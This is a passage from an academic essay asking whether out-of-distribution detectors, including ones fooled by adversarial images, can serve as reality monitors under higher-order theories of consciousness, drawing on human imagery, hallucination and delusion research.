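One can also hold that a detector is a reality monitor because of its role, meaning the kind of signal it sorts and how its verdict affects the rest of the system. This view differs from the arguments for disqualifying or excusing fooled detectors, which both focus on the detectors' mistakes. A detector might have this role even if it is easily fooled, or lack it even if no attacker could fool it. The case for the view comes from work on why brains need a monitor and from what PRM's advocates require of machines.

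### Why brains need a monitor

In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that the problem of telling imagination from reality arises from how the brain imagines. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door can picture turning it, but this helps only if the pictured couch moves as a real one would. Imagination therefore has to draw on what the brain has learned through perception.

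A brain could run simulations in a complete duplicate of its perceptual system. It would never confuse imagination with perception, because activity in the duplicate would always be imaginary, but the duplicate would waste a lot of neural resources. The brain could instead copy only the representations it needs into a separate system. This would also avoid confusion, but the copies would lack the learned connections that determine what happens next, just as a photograph of a video game can't continue the game. Finally, the brain could reuse the perceptual system itself, which brain imaging and single-cell recordings suggest people do. Only this option creates ambiguity, because activity in the system could come from either seeing a couch or imagining one.

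Dijkstra and colleagues discuss only brains, but their reasoning suggests that most image classifiers don't have this problem. In an ordinary feedforward classifier, activity passes only from the image to the label, and the same image always produces the same activity. The classifier doesn't picture, remember or expect anything, so a detector that reads its activity has no imagined signals to detect.

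This doesn't rule out every detector, because PRM's monitor also guards against noise, and HOT-1 covers noisy perception modules as well as generative ones. A classifier that randomly switches off some of its units while it runs has activity that doesn't come from the scene, and so does one whose camera produces static. Engineers could also build a network that imagines, using a module Butlin and colleagues describe, which starts from a goal, such as visualizing an apple, and drives the perceptual layers from above. A monitor in that network would have to tell imagined activity from perceived activity, as the brain does. But software is easy to copy, so the engineers could instead run the simulations in a second copy of the network, or have the program label every image it generates, and then nothing would have to judge the source from the activity.

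### Familiarity and source

Familiarity may be a poor guide to where a signal came from, even in a system that generates some of its own signals. The table shows what a perfect familiarity detector and a perfect reality monitor would do in four cases.

| | From the world | From inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A dog in the room: both accept | A vivid memory of a dog: the detector accepts, the monitor rejects |
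| Novel | An animal never seen before: the detector rejects, the monitor accepts | A first attempt to imagine jelly made of tea: both reject |

One can work out how well the detector would do the monitor's job. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to everything familiar and 0 to everything novel. Let *a* be the share of real signals that are familiar and *b* the share of internally generated signals that are. A real signal outranks an internal one when the real one is familiar and the internal one is novel, and the two tie when both are familiar or both are novel. Counting ties as one half,

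$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\right]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

If 90 percent of real signals are familiar, and the internal signals are mostly random noise, so that only 20 percent of them look familiar, then familiarity separates the two with an AUROC of 0.85. If the internal signals are memories and expectations, and 95 percent of them are familiar, the AUROC falls to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Familiarity helps distinguish real signals from noise but not from memories, because memories come from past experience. A detector could therefore do its own task perfectly, even under attack, and still be useless as a reality monitor.

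The distinction also affects whether an attack counts as fooling a reality monitor. If a reality monitor's job is to judge whether a signal came from outside, a detector that accepts a slightly altered picture of a house number has not misjudged the source, because the picture is still in front of the camera.

A defender of the detector can reply that HOT-2 concerns reliability, which requires more than an outside cause. If a classifier represents a house number as a frog, the representation is inaccurate even though a real picture caused it. Butlin and colleagues' second-order networks estimate this kind of accuracy, and might learn to do so by comparing the senses, for example by checking a sound against visual input. On this reading, the detector and the monitor share a task, and the attack causes an error in it. PRM's description supports both readings. Judging that a signal "reflects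 the world as it is right now" is a judgment about accuracy, while judging that it is "internally generated" is a judgment about its source. The two judgments mostly agree in a brain that perceives well, but they differ in a classifier that confidently mislabels real pictures.

### Failures without an attacker

Detectors may not measure familiarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a score based on a classifier's features measures how far those features are from the ones seen in training, while a score based on its logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither score is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, and this mismatch causes errors on unaltered images.

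In one experiment they trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then used dogs as outliers. Training had not rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Scores based on logits can mistake familiar inputs for outliers and outliers for familiar inputs. A familiar kind of photograph can leave a network unsure which label to choose if it contains several labelled objects. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with outliers, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and every logit-based score they tried on these pictures performed close to chance. They also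 tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, logit-based scores accepted more than 60 percent of outliers on average. The problem also occurs with text. A language model that judged with 96 percent accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets.

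The usual remedies only partly help. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger networks do better, but even with features from the largest one they tested, trained on internet-scale data, a classifier that had seen examples of the outliers fell more than 5 AUROC points short of separating them perfectly from familiar images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have found further differences in the same features.

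Another approach is to model how common each kind of input is in the training data and use that as the score. A simple example from Li and colleagues shows why this can go wrong. Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, outliers follow one with a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the correct mean scores each input by how close it is to 0, which gives an AUROC of

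$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2+\left(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2\approx 0.86.$$

A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 gives lower numbers higher scores. Its AUROC is Φ(√2), or about 0.92, the best any score can achieve here. The more accurate model does worse because it also penalizes very low numbers, which are almost never outliers. The best score depends on what the outliers are like, so even an exact model of familiar data is not enough to detect them well.

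These failures support the view that robustness is the wrong test. The dogs passed as familiar without any alteration, so a defense that kept scores steady under small changes would have preserved their wrong scores. The failures also make it more plausible that some scores track the wrong thing even in normal conditions. However, Li and colleagues chose several of their cases to expose weaknesses, and they accept that the same methods sometimes give reasonable results on standard tests, so a score that is a useful proxy for familiarity in one setting can be nearly worthless in another.

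### What the verdict does

PRM's advocates also require the monitor's verdict to go to the system that forms beliefs. The indicator HOT-3, which is based on this condition, requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and this system must be strongly disposed to believe what the monitor accepts.

One reason for the condition is that conscious experience is hard to disbelieve. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Michel makes the same point about headaches, which no one can reason away. Another reason is that something has to make the monitor's verdict mean "real". The verdict might be just a number, and calling it a "reality tag" doesn't give it that meaning. As Butlin and colleagues explain PRM, the tag means "real" because the system as a whole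 tends to take tagged content to be real. This is close to Millikan's idea that the content of a signal depends on the system that uses it.

Michel's robot shows what such a role involves. It has the urge to believe that something red is there even when it knows that nothing red is, and telling it again doesn't remove the urge. If an engineer made the monitor unable to detect the red sensor's signal, the robot would form no perceptual beliefs about red, however strong that signal was. Beliefs formed through the monitor therefore differ from the robot's other beliefs, which it can revise when it learns something new. Michel tentatively suggests that a robot like this, if it also judged how similar colors are by how its own sensors respond, would be as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like.

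A fooled detector usually has a much smaller effect. Suppose an attack raises an outlier's score from 0.2 to 0.7, past a threshold of 0.6. The flag then changes from "reject" to "accept", and perhaps an alarm fails to sound. If the engineers know about the attack, they can add a line of code that ignores the flag, and nothing else in the system will counteract the change. The classifier's label for the image is the same whether or not the detector is running.

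Butlin and colleagues sketch how to give the verdict a larger role. A higher-level network would use attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh different parts of their input, to work out how relevant each percept is to its current goal. It would then multiply the relevance *m<sub>i</sub>* of each percept by the monitor's tag *r<sub>i</sub>*, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{influence}_i=m_i\,r_i.$$

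A percept with a relevance of 0.8 and a tag of 0.05 has an influence of 0.04. If an attack on the monitor raises the tag to 0.95, the influence rises to 0.76. The higher-level network can't change the tags, so the percept would keep its influence even if the network had learned about the attack. The result would be something like a hallucination. On the role view, being this easy to fool would be a serious defect in the monitor, but no reason to deny that the system has a monitor.

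This design provides the strong disposition but not the general system for forming beliefs. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a system might meet that requirement if it reasons about how to reach its goals and acts on the result.

### Lau and generative adversarial networks

Lau has suggested that generative adversarial networks may already have HOT-1, thanks to the generator, and HOT-2, thanks to the discriminator. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 128 Hakwan Lau*), he used the comparison more narrowly, to answer some philosophers who had rejected higher-order theories because they thought it implausible that the brain would develop an extra mechanism just to monitor perception. Lau replied that engineers who were only trying to solve a practical problem had ended up with something very similar, so evolution could have done so too. This argument doesn't require any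 existing network to be conscious.

In Butlin and colleagues' design for implementing PRM with such a network, the discriminator is only one part. A perception network interprets real sensory data, a threshold turns the discriminator's output into a "real" tag, and a further system relies on the tagged percepts. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator's output is used only to train the two networks, and engineers often discard the discriminator afterward. OpenGAN keeps it and uses its output for detection, but that output still isn't connected to beliefs.

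Michel and Lau concluded that the AI systems of the time did not meet PRM's conditions, emphasizing that the connection to general belief and rational decision-making was missing. In 2023 Butlin and colleagues knew of no attempt to implement the theory, although they thought standard methods were enough for most of it.

### Looking for the role in a working system

A simple program could print the robot's remark about its urge to believe in something red. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* cites such imitation as the reason assessments have moved from behavior to internal architecture. Researchers have to intervene inside the system to find out whether a monitor has the role HOT-3 describes.

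One way to test a monitor's role is to remove it and see what changes. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with small artificial agents that acted in a simulated grid. Each had a self-model, a component that received the agent's internal state and intended action but no direct input from the world. Without it, the agents' confidence no longer matched how often they were right, but they performed their task about as well as before, which Phua compares to blindsight. The results, from at most 20 training runs per condition, suggest that the self-model affected confidence but hardly affected action. That role is narrower than HOT-3 requires, but larger than that of a detector that only outputs a flag.

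Researchers can also look for the beliefs that a monitor would have to influence. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested two language models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, for HOT-3. They gave the models misleading claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the correct answer. They copied each model's internal states during its reasoning into a second run that prompted it to describe them, and checked whether "Paris" or "New York" appeared in the description. They measured the strength of each belief by the share of states that yielded the matching answer. Strengthening one belief internally steered the model to that answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases. The models could also often predict these measurements of their own beliefs better than chance.

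Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues take this as support for HOT-3, and it is good evidence that internal states resembling beliefs drive the models' answers. But it doesn't show that the models have a reality monitor, because the models monitored the strength of a belief about geography rather than the reliability of a perceptual signal. The beliefs also shifted when the prompt gave a more or less credible source for the misleading claim, whereas the robot's urge would persist despite such information. An image detector has roughly the opposite shortcoming, since it assesses perceptual states but has no beliefs to influence.

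### A box wired to beliefs

Role can't be all that matters. Suppose an engineer replaced the robot's monitor with a box that accepted or rejected each signal at random, like the toss of a coin. The robot would still have stubborn urges to believe whatever the box accepted, but the box would monitor nothing. What it lacks is any connection between its verdicts and the source of the signals. Bayes' rule shows how much an acceptance should change the odds that a signal is real:

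$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{accept})}{P(\text{noise}\mid\text{accept})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{noise})}\times\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{noise})}.$$

For the box, the last ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so its acceptance of a signal is no evidence that the signal is real. A monitor that accepts 84 percent of real signals and 16 percent of noise has a ratio of 5.25. If real signals and noise are equally common, a signal it accepts has an 84 percent chance of being real.

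HOT-3 already excludes the box, because it requires beliefs to follow the outputs of metacognitive monitoring, and a coin toss isn't monitoring. Butlin and colleagues note that HOT-1, HOT-2 and HOT-3 build on one another, and that, according to PRM, all of its indicators are necessary for consciousness. The dependence runs only one way, so a detector could satisfy HOT-2 without HOT-3. It would then be a slightly better candidate for consciousness than a system with neither, but PRM would still imply that it isn't conscious, even if it were made more robust.

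Some degree of accuracy is therefore part of the role, which brings error rates back in. But the errors that count are those in the conditions where the system actually forms its beliefs. Suppose an attack exchanges the monitor's two acceptance rates, so that it accepts 16 percent of real signals and 84 percent of noise. If every signal were under attack, the ratio would be 0.19, and an acceptance would be evidence that the signal was noise. If only 1 percent of signals were under attack, the ratio would be

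$$\frac{0.99\times 0.84+0.01\times 0.16}{0.99\times 0.16+0.01\times 0.84}\approx 5.0,$$

hardly lower than the original 5.25. It would fall to 1, the same as for the box, only if half of all signals were under attack. A system that rarely meets an attacker can thus rely on a monitor that any attacker could fool.

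## Whether people's reality-monitoring errors have the same pattern

PRM allows for errors in human reality monitoring, but this supports the case for a fooled detector only if the detector's errors are like the human ones. Psychologists have studied the human errors for more than a century, mostly by having people imagine something while they look at a faint picture or at nothing. Unlike blindsight, these errors occur in healthy people, and the experimenter can control what is on the screen and, to some extent, what the person imagines.

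### Mistaking a picture for imagination

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain place on a wall, and secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) recounts that none of the participants noticed the pictures. They made remarks such as "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". Psychologists call this false rejection of a real picture the Perky effect.

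People mistake a real picture for an imagined one only when the picture is faint. Once it is clearly visible, they correctly identify it as real, according to the review *Perceptual reality monitoring* by Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022).

In 1970 Segal and Fusella measured the effect with signal detection theory. Gershman summarizes their result as a loss of sensitivity during imagery, especially when the imagined and real stimuli involved the same sense, so people had not simply adopted a stricter criterion. But the monitor may not have caused this loss. Imagining something takes effort and uses the visual system, so the real signal may already have been weaker when it reached the monitor.

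Dijkstra and Fleming report that the Perky effect has also steadily declined over the years and eventually reversed, so that imagery made people more likely to report a stimulus. Perky's result might have been a false positive from a small sample, or her participants might have used a very strict criterion because hardly anyone in 1910 expected a picture to appear on a bare wall.

The signal detection model shows how much a strict criterion could explain. Suppose that noise has a mean of 0, faint pictures have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The criterion that gives the fewest errors depends on how likely a picture is:

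$$c^*=1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P(\text{no picture})}{P(\text{picture})}.$$

If a picture is as likely to be present as absent, the best criterion is 1. If someone thinks there is only a 1 percent chance of a picture, the best criterion rises to 3.3, and they will accept just 10 percent of the faint pictures. Even if imagining the same object adds 1 to the signal, they will accept only 38 percent. But they will accept 96 percent of brighter pictures with a mean of 5, even without imagery. The model therefore produces something like Perky's result, including its restriction to faint pictures, without imagery suppressing perception.

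### Mistaking imagination for a picture

People who take part in many trials soon learn that real pictures may appear, which changes how they interpret what they see. Dijkstra and Fleming avoided this by testing many people online, with only one critical trial each. Participants looked at flickering static, imagined tilted stripes, and rated how vivid their imagery was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The researchers then asked participants whether there had been stripes on the screen or only in their imagination.

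They compared three models of how people decide. Let *X* be the strength of the real stripes, *V* the strength of imagined stripes with the same tilt, and *P* the evidence that stripes are on the screen. Leaving out a weighting factor, the models are

$$P_{\text{separate}}=X,\qquad P_{\text{Perky}}=X-V,\qquad P_{\text{mixed}}=X+V.$$

In each model, people judge the stripes to be real if *P* exceeds a threshold. Suppose *X* and *V* are both 1.5 and the threshold is 2.5. If the brain keeps the two signals separate, *P* is 1.5 and the person judges the stripes to be imagined. If the brain discounts whatever the person intended to imagine, *P* falls to 0. If the brain adds the signals together, *P* is 3 and the person judges the stripes to be real. Imagining stripes at right angles leaves *P* at 1.5 in all three models.

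The results from 272 people fit the mixed model. Of those who imagined stripes with the same tilt as the real ones, 41 percent judged the real stripes to be real, compared with 25 percent of those who imagined the other tilt. Within the same-tilt group, people who judged the stripes to be real also rated their own imagery as more vivid, with an average of 3.12 compared with 2.16 for the rest. The real stripes seem to have strengthened what people experienced as imagination.

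Some participants might have misunderstood the question and rated the stripes they saw instead of the ones they imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment in which no stripes ever appeared, and kept recruiting until 40 people had reported seeing them. Those 40 were about 12 percent of the final sample of 339. Their imagery ratings on that trial were again higher (2.80) than those of people who correctly answered that they had only imagined the stripes (2.29).

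One finding fits poorly with a threshold that is the same for everyone. In the first experiment's same-tilt group, people who mistook real stripes for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than people who correctly judged the stripes real. If everyone shared a threshold, stronger imagery should have made them more likely to judge the stripes real. The difference was small and only narrowly significant, but it would make sense if people set their thresholds partly by how vivid their imagery usually is.

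A single trial can't separate a person's sensitivity from their criterion. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) measured both in 96 people, who each had up to 288 trials of looking for faint stripes that were present half the time. The average results correspond to people reporting 74 percent of the real stripes without imagery, and reporting stripes in 12 percent of the trials that had none. When they imagined the same stripes, these figures rose to 80 and 23 percent. Sensitivity fell slightly (*d*′ went from 1.82 to 1.58), but most of the change was in the criterion.

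A further experiment with 98 people found a similar shift whether they expected stripes in 20 or 80 percent of trials. In a third experiment, with 36 people, imagining stripes at right angles left the criterion almost unchanged but reduced *d*′ from 2.01 to 1.49. So the effect on the criterion depended on what people imagined, while the loss of sensitivity may have come from the distraction of doing two things at once.

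Participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, since the shift was larger in those who said afterward that imagery had influenced them. But people with more vivid imagery also had more lenient criteria in all three experiments, even in trials without imagery, which a wish to please the researchers would not easily explain. It is less clear whether imagery adds activity of its own or makes visual neurons more responsive to stripe-like patterns in the static. In the second case, people would be misreading the screen more than mistaking what they imagined for something on it.

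Imagery can also mislead people's memory. Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, showed 26 people 45 words alone and 45 words with pictures, without mentioning a memory test. On average, they later remembered seeing a picture with 9.5 of the words shown alone and 25.4 of the words shown with pictures. Some of the false memories were probably guesses, and others may have come from images that people formed spontaneously while reading, which the researchers could not observe directly.

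### What seeing and imagining share

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (*Neuron*, 2025), Dijkstra's group scanned people's brains during a similar task with faint stripes. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a mid-level visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and its fluctuations predicted on which trials people would confuse the two. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a proposal that the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, then compares this activity with a threshold. To show that the activity causes judgments about what is real, researchers would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seemed more or less real. Dijkstra says her group plans to do so.

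Brain scans can't show whether imagery and perception use the same neurons. *How our brain distinguishes imagination and reality* (2023) points out that a millimeter of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so the two could look alike in a scan and still use different ones.

Wadia and colleagues (2026) recorded from individual neurons in 16 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Their paper in *Science*, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, concerns the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus. They described each object by a list of features *f*, taken from a deep neural network, and found that about 80 percent of the visually responsive neurons had a preferred direction *u* among these features. Such a neuron's firing rate is roughly

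$$r=r_0+k\,(u\cdot f),$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> and *k* are constants. If a neuron's direction is (0.8, 0.6), an object with features (3, 1) gives a product of 3.0 and one with features (1, 2) gives 2.0, so the neuron fires more for the first object.

Six of the patients then closed their eyes and imagined objects they had seen. According to the summary published with the paper, 43 of 107 neurons of this type became active again and followed the same rule closely enough for the researchers to reconstruct the imagined objects. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, call this rare evidence from single neurons that imagery reuses a perceptual code.

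The result supports the idea that people confuse imagery with perception because the two are alike in content, but it complicates the idea that people tell the two apart by strength. In Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), Wadia says the neurons reactivated with "roughly equal strength". Their firing strength would therefore be of little use to a monitor that relied on those neurons alone. However, about 60 percent of the neurons did not reactivate. If those neurons contributed nothing, the total response to an imagined object would be about 40 percent of the response to a seen one, and a monitor that added up the whole population could still use strength. The researchers could easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object, but this doesn't show which difference the brain uses.

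PRM predicts a signal about the source that is separate from strength. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) searched two existing sets of brain scans for this signal. They found areas in the frontal, parietal and occipital cortex where activity differed between seeing and imagining in ways that seemed unrelated to the object. They present these areas as candidates for a direct test. If the signal exists, some human errors may be unrelated to how strong an image is.

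### Hallucinations

A person who hallucinates has a much more serious version of the same problem. In 1985 the psychologists Richard Bentall and Peter Slade asked people to listen for a voice in noise. Patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated were about as sensitive to the voice as patients who had not, but had a more lenient criterion for reporting one. Students who were prone to hallucinations differed from other students in the same way. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one.

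Bentall later proposed that hallucinations result from a failure of source monitoring, the ability to tell internal from external information. *Hallucinations* (Kumar, Soren and Chaudhury, 2009) reviews evidence for this view, including evidence that people who hallucinate tend to attribute their own thoughts to an outside source.

Brain structure provides some further support. In 2015 Jane Garrison and colleagues measured the paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the front of the brain, in 113 people with schizophrenia and 40 without. The fold was shorter in patients who hallucinated than in those who didn't, and hallucinations were about 20 percent more likely for each centimeter the fold was shorter. It lies in the medial prefrontal cortex, which many researchers associate with reality monitoring, though the evidence for that association is limited. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*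 (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) combined nine brain-imaging studies with 172 participants and found that few regions survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The right medial prefrontal cortex appeared at a looser threshold. Those studies also tested whether people could remember the source of something, which may not be the same ability as judging the source at the time.

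Expectation offers a different explanation. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett repeatedly paired a visual pattern with a faint tone until people sometimes heard the tone when only the pattern appeared. People who heard voices in daily life had more of these conditioned hallucinations, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. The researchers' model attributed this to giving too much weight to expectations. In a simplified version, what a person hears is a weighted average of what they expect and what reaches their ears:

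$$\text{percept}=w\times\text{expectation}+(1-w)\times\text{input}.$$

Suppose the expectation is 1, the input is 0, and the monitor accepts anything above 0.6. If expectation has a weight of 0.5, the percept is 0.5 and the monitor rejects it, but if the weight is 0.7, the percept is 0.7 and the monitor accepts it. The monitor's criterion is the same in both cases, so the error comes from the signal it receives. Researchers who recorded only people's yes-or-no answers could easily mistake this error for a lenient criterion.

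Seeing a person who isn't in the room is also very different from thinking one saw faint stripes in static. A lenient monitor can accept a stray signal, but it doesn't create a detailed and lasting one. Suppose a monitor accepts noise 31 percent of the time, as in the earlier example where all activity rises by 0.5. If the noise at each moment is independent, the chance of accepting it ten times in a row is 0.31<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 120,000. On its own, the monitor would produce brief flickers rather than a steady figure. Noise in the brain isn't fully independent from moment to moment, but something still has to give the hallucination its content.

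Several theories therefore hold that hallucinations require more than a monitoring error. Kumar and colleagues describe a model by Collerton and colleagues in which complex visual hallucinations require both impaired vision and abnormal attention. Vivid imagery may also contribute. The 2022 review by Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming reports that it is associated with visual hallucinations in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, but that some people have extremely strong imagery and still experience it as imagined. For most people, a strong internal signal or a weak monitor may be harmful only when the two occur together.

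### Faces that feel wrongly familiar

A detector scores how familiar an input is, so the closest human counterparts to its errors may be delusions about who people are. Someone with the Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced a person they know well, such as a spouse, which is like a detector rejecting a familiar input. Someone with the Fregoli delusion believes that strangers are a familiar person in disguise, which is like a detector accepting an unfamiliar input. Neither person mistakes imagination for perception, because the face they see is real and they can describe it accurately.

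According to one explanation, a familiar face normally triggers an emotional response, which researchers can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Patients with Capgras lack this response, so the spouse looks right but feels like a stranger. In Fregoli the response may be too strong, so a stranger feels like someone the patient knows.

An abnormal response doesn't always lead to a delusion. Gershman describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain, whose skin conductance response is the same for familiar and unfamiliar faces. They still recognize the people they know and don't think those people are impostors. Other patients find strangers' faces highly familiar but don't believe they know them. The second group is better evidence because skin conductance measures a bodily response, and the first group may never have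 felt that anything was wrong.

Max Coltheart and colleagues conclude that a delusion has two causes, an abnormal experience and a fault in how the patient evaluates it. In Gershman's account, the generator produces the abnormal content and the discriminator wrongly endorses it. Coltheart described the fault as an inability to take in evidence against the delusion. Ryan McKay objected that the patients had no trouble taking in the strange experience. He suggested that patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains the experience and too little to how likely the idea was beforehand.

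Suppose the odds that an impostor has replaced someone's spouse are 1 to 1,000,000, and that a missing feeling of familiarity is 1,000 times as likely with an impostor as with the real spouse. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the spouse is an impostor, so the person should look for another explanation. Someone who ignored the prior odds would put the odds of an impostor at 1,000 to 1.

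If Coltheart and Gershman are right that Capgras delusion requires two faults, a detector alone can reproduce only one of them. It can give a familiar face a low score, but whether that leads to a belief in an impostor depends on how the rest of the system uses the score. Capgras cases therefore support the view that a monitor's role matters as well as its error rate, but they are weaker support for excusing attacked detectors. A Capgras patient has a fault that an ordinary view of the spouse is enough to trigger, whereas an attacked detector is working normally and errs only because someone has altered the image.

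### How the errors compare

Human errors depend on the strength of the signal. More vivid imagery makes people more likely to report something that isn't there, and brighter pictures make the Perky effect disappear. Attacks on detectors also do more damage as the perturbation budget grows, but the budget measures the size of the change, not the strength of the picture. Random noise with the same budget does very little, so the pattern of the change matters most.

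The closest test to Perky's would be to attack a familiar image at several levels of contrast and see whether the false rejections stopped at higher contrast. Attack studies such as those by Azizmalayeri and colleagues and by Stoica and colleagues vary the attack budget or the detector instead. In the linear detector described earlier, doubling a familiar image's pixel values would raise its score from 1.0 to 2.0, and the attack would reduce it only to 1.04, well above the threshold of 0.6. But many images are too bright for their pixel values to be doubled, and a deep network's score needn't rise with contrast.

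Changing the criterion would correct much of the human error but almost none of the detector's. The table compares the human *d*′ values from the 2021 experiments, converted to AUROC, with Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results for a vision transformer scored by its maximum softmax probability.

| | AUROC normally | AUROC when disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| People imagining the same stripes | 0.90 | 0.87 |
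| People imagining stripes at right angles | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Detector, attack on outliers | 0.975 | 0.172 |
| Detector, attack on both groups | 0.975 | 0.002 |

When people imagine the stripes they are looking for, a stricter criterion would remove most of the extra false acceptances with little downside. Imagining other stripes reduces sensitivity more, and no criterion can restore it, but people still perform far above chance. When an attacker has reversed a detector's ranking, every threshold gives poor results. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the detector's attackers searched for the most damaging change to each image, while the psychologists only asked people to imagine something.

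People are also more likely to confuse what they imagine with what they see when the two are similar. Imagining left-tilted stripes makes them more willing to report seeing left-tilted stripes, but imagining right-tilted ones does not. This may be because imagining an object partly recreates the neural activity that seeing it causes, as Wadia and colleagues found when they recorded from neurons. By contrast, an adversarially altered picture of a house number looks nothing like the animals and vehicles that the detector mistakes it for. Detectors make more humanlike errors when nobody attacks them. For example, a network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks accepted pictures of dogs.

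But people judge resemblance by looking at the image, while a detector scores the network's features. If an attack makes the features of a house number nearly match those of a frog, the detector is confusing two things that are similar in the only form it receives. Researchers could test this by reconstructing pictures from the features of attacked outliers, much as Wadia and colleagues reconstructed imagined objects from the activity of neurons. A recognizable frog would suggest a confusion of content like the human one, while a meaningless pattern would suggest that the detector had accepted something unlike any familiar image. Attack studies usually report AUROC, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

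People can sometimes discover their errors from other cues, but confidence is not a reliable one. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) repeated the stripes task with 102 people and then another 111, and asked how sure they were of each answer. People who knew that imagery was biasing them should have been less sure when they reported stripes while imagining them. Participants were no less sure, and in the second experiment they were slightly surer. Afterward, participants in the second experiment rated the effect of imagining the same stripes at 68, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it made them much more likely to report stripes. So they knew about the bias in general but didn't use this knowledge on individual trials. Their ratings also didn't match how far their own criterion had moved, so they may have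 been relying on a general belief about imagination.

Outside the laboratory, people have more cues to what is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate because of poor eyesight, generally know that the hallucinations aren't real, and lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagined a pink elephant very vividly would probably still not think it was real, because pink elephants don't exist.

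A detector that returns a single score has nothing to check that score against, but a larger system might. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed that a detector can remain fairly reliable while an attack fools the classifier, at least until the attacker targets both. Tests on single still images leave out the cues that people find most useful, such as whether the rest of the scene makes sense and whether an object changes as expected when they move. Testing whether these cues would expose an attack requires a system that has them and can act on them.

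## Whether people can be fooled by small designed changes

In the experiments on imagination, nobody searched for the image most likely to mislead each person. PRM implies that conscious people have working reality monitors, so if such a search could fool people as easily as it fools detectors, being fooled this way would not by itself disqualify a detector. Researchers have since shown designed images to people and monkeys, mostly in object recognition tasks.

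### An attacker without the gradient

An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so the usual method is to design an image that fools a stand-in network and show it to a person. Images that fool one network often fool others, especially if they fool several stand-ins at once, but the method depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target.

The linear detector with 3,072 weights of equal size shows how much a poor stand-in costs. If the stand-in has the right sign for a share *p* of the weights, the attack shifts the detector's score by

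$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

If each pixel can change by at most 8/255, an attacker who has the sign of every weight right can shift the detector's score by 0.96, and a typical outlier needs a shift of only 0.4 to pass as in-distribution. With 55 percent of the signs right, the shift is about 0.10, and the detector looks robust. The attacker would need about 71 percent right to reach 0.4. When people resist an altered image, the reason may be that human vision is robust or that the attacker had the wrong weights.

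### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

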